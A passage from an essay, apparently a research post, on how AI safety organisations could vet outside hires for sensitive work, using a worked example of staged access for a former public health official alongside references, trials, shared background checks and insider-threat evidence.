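| Professional vetting | Confirmation of identity, past jobs and court records | Fees, delay and legal duties; little information about discretion |
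| Staged access | Evidence from the job itself, while the possible damage is small | Slower work, and systems that can separate levels of access |

A work trial can be much shorter than the four weeks that some employers suggested to MATS. *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* points out that paying a freelancer for a couple of days is much cheaper than hiring someone full-time, and that the organisation loses little if the person is a poor fit. A commenter on *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work* cautions that a staff member has to define the task and document what good work looks like, and that a short contract doesn't justify full vetting even though bad work still does damage. Sensitive organisations therefore have good reason to use only public material in short trials.

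Trials also favour people who are free to do them. A public official may need permission for outside paid work, and asking for it could reveal the job search. In that case, the employer could watch the candidate do a two-hour exercise instead and treat the first month of employment as the trial.

A fellowship gives a mentor time to form an informed opinion of an applicant, but the applicant must first get in without a reference from one. Most programmes also look for researchers. By one count in 2026, only about seven fellowships were for people in other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows that year. Someone with Miriam's experience may reasonably feel she has already proved she can do a job.

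Structured references are probably the most useful option for the effort they take. The standard evaluations that MATS proposes for its fellows would also work for outside supervisors, if the forms required comparisons and examples. If a candidate left a job in conflict, a supervisor from an earlier job could write the reference.

Employers could share the cost of professional checks. Constellation's *Talent Fellows / Contractors* advertised for people to review more than 10,000 applications for AI safety organisations, partly by making reference calls. A service like this could ring Miriam's referees once on behalf of several employers. It might have the duties of a consumer reporting agency. If it misunderstood a referee, she could be turned down for several jobs at once. She should be able to see and correct what it passes on.

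Staged access means giving a new hire sensitive access in steps, as colleagues observe them at work. The employer sets out in advance what each step includes, what it expects to see before the next one, and who will approve it. It should apply the same steps to everyone in the post, including people with excellent vouches. If only outsiders go through the steps, colleagues will soon treat them as a sign of suspicion.

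### Miriam's first six months

The manager begins with Miriam's work history. Public health officials know patients' names and learn of outbreaks before they are announced, and reporters and politicians press them for this information. Miriam has therefore had far more chances to break a confidence than most young AI researchers, and more people could have noticed if she had.

The manager asks who gave Miriam confidential material in each job and chooses three of those people: a retired director, the head of a hospital laboratory, and a press officer who has moved to another agency. None of them works with her current boss. The manager rings the laboratory and the agency through their main switchboards and asks a former colleague to confirm the director's identity. The press officer remembers that a reporter once pushed Miriam to name a school with an outbreak. Miriam refused and told the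 press office about the call within minutes.

At the interview, the manager asks Miriam what she would do if a model gave a partly correct answer to a dangerous question, whom she would tell, and what she would leave out of the written report. She doesn't ask which AI safety events Miriam has attended. Miriam doesn't know the field's terms, but she asks who needs the detail and whether the report might become public. The manager makes a conditional offer and, after giving the required notice and getting Miriam's consent, pays a firm to confirm her identity and employment. She also gives Miriam the following plan in writing.

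| Period | Access | What her supervisor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Published tests and public models | Whether she asks when she is unsure what is confidential |
| Month 2 | Confidential schedules and draft reports without hazardous details | Whether she stores and shares them correctly |
| Months 3 and 4 | A tenth of the hazardous test questions, on the nonprofit's computers | Whether she reports mistakes promptly |
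| Months 5 and 6 | Half of the questions, and unreleased models alongside a colleague | How she answers outsiders who ask for results |
| After a review | Everything the post needs | The same logging and yearly review as other staff |

In month 3, Miriam sends a summary containing one test question to a colleague who isn't supposed to see it. She notices and rings her supervisor within ten minutes, and the colleague deletes the file. Under the plan, a promptly reported mistake leads to a change in procedure and doesn't delay the next step, to keep new hires from hiding mistakes. The supervisor changes the mailing list, and Miriam moves on as scheduled.

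In month 5, an official she knew in her old job asks how a company's new model did. Miriam says she can't discuss it and tells her supervisor. At the end of month 6, a colleague who has not supervised her reads the notes and approves full access. People at the nonprofit can now vouch for her, but only for what they have seen.

Some invented figures show how informative this can be. Suppose that in each month of work with confidential material, colleagues have a 25% chance of discovering an unreported lapse by a careless hire, and a 5% chance of discovering one by a careful hire. Five months with no such discovery would cut the odds that the hire is careless to less than a third of what they were. If Miriam's references had lowered the risk of carelessness to 4.5%, it would now be about 1.4%. At these rates, colleagues would also discover at least one unreported lapse by nearly a quarter of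 careful hires within five months, so a single one should lead to a conversation and a slower pace, but not automatically to dismissal.

The steps also limit the damage Miriam could do in the meantime. Over the six months, she has had access to a fifth of the test questions on average. But the nonprofit has learned almost nothing about whether she would steal them.

### The employers' reply

Many employers would say they don't have the time for all this. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers wanted people who could "hit the ground running", and senior researchers have little time for supervision. One organisation in the 2026 interviews had received 670 applications for a single job. If a supervisor spent five hours a week on each of five finalists during four-week trials, the trials would take 100 hours of the supervisor's time, or two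 and a half working weeks.

This is a good argument against long trials for many candidates, but a weaker one against Miriam's plan. Her supervisor would spend about 44 hours with her in total if they met for three hours a week for two months and one hour a week for the next four months. A well-connected hire would need much of that time too. Miriam may need more help learning about AI safety, and people in the field disagree about how much. Several people in the earlier round of the interview study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks, and one organisation had hired someone who did. A commenter doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring.

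Pallais argues that employers try out too few newcomers because other employers and the workers themselves get much of the benefit. If the nonprofit spends 44 hours finding out that Miriam is excellent, a richer AI company can hire her away the next year. Funders who want more experienced people in the field could therefore pay for some of the supervision.

Employers are right that trials rarely reveal disloyalty. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined insiders' sabotage of computer systems. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005), events at work such as a dismissal or a dispute triggered most of the 49 incidents, and most of the attackers were disgruntled former employees. No trial before hiring could have revealed a grievance that didn't exist yet. Some organisations had left former employees' access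 active, which an employer can prevent without judging anyone's character.

But a vouch has the same weakness, so an employer that fears disloyalty has a reason to limit and monitor everyone's access, and little reason to prefer people with friends in the field.

The reply is most convincing for the few jobs with custody of model weights, where a gradual start may be impossible because the first real step exposes everything. A company could reasonably refuse to hire any newcomer directly into such a job, however warmly people vouch for them. Instead, it could hire newcomers for less sensitive work and let them apply after a year or two, on the same terms as everyone else.
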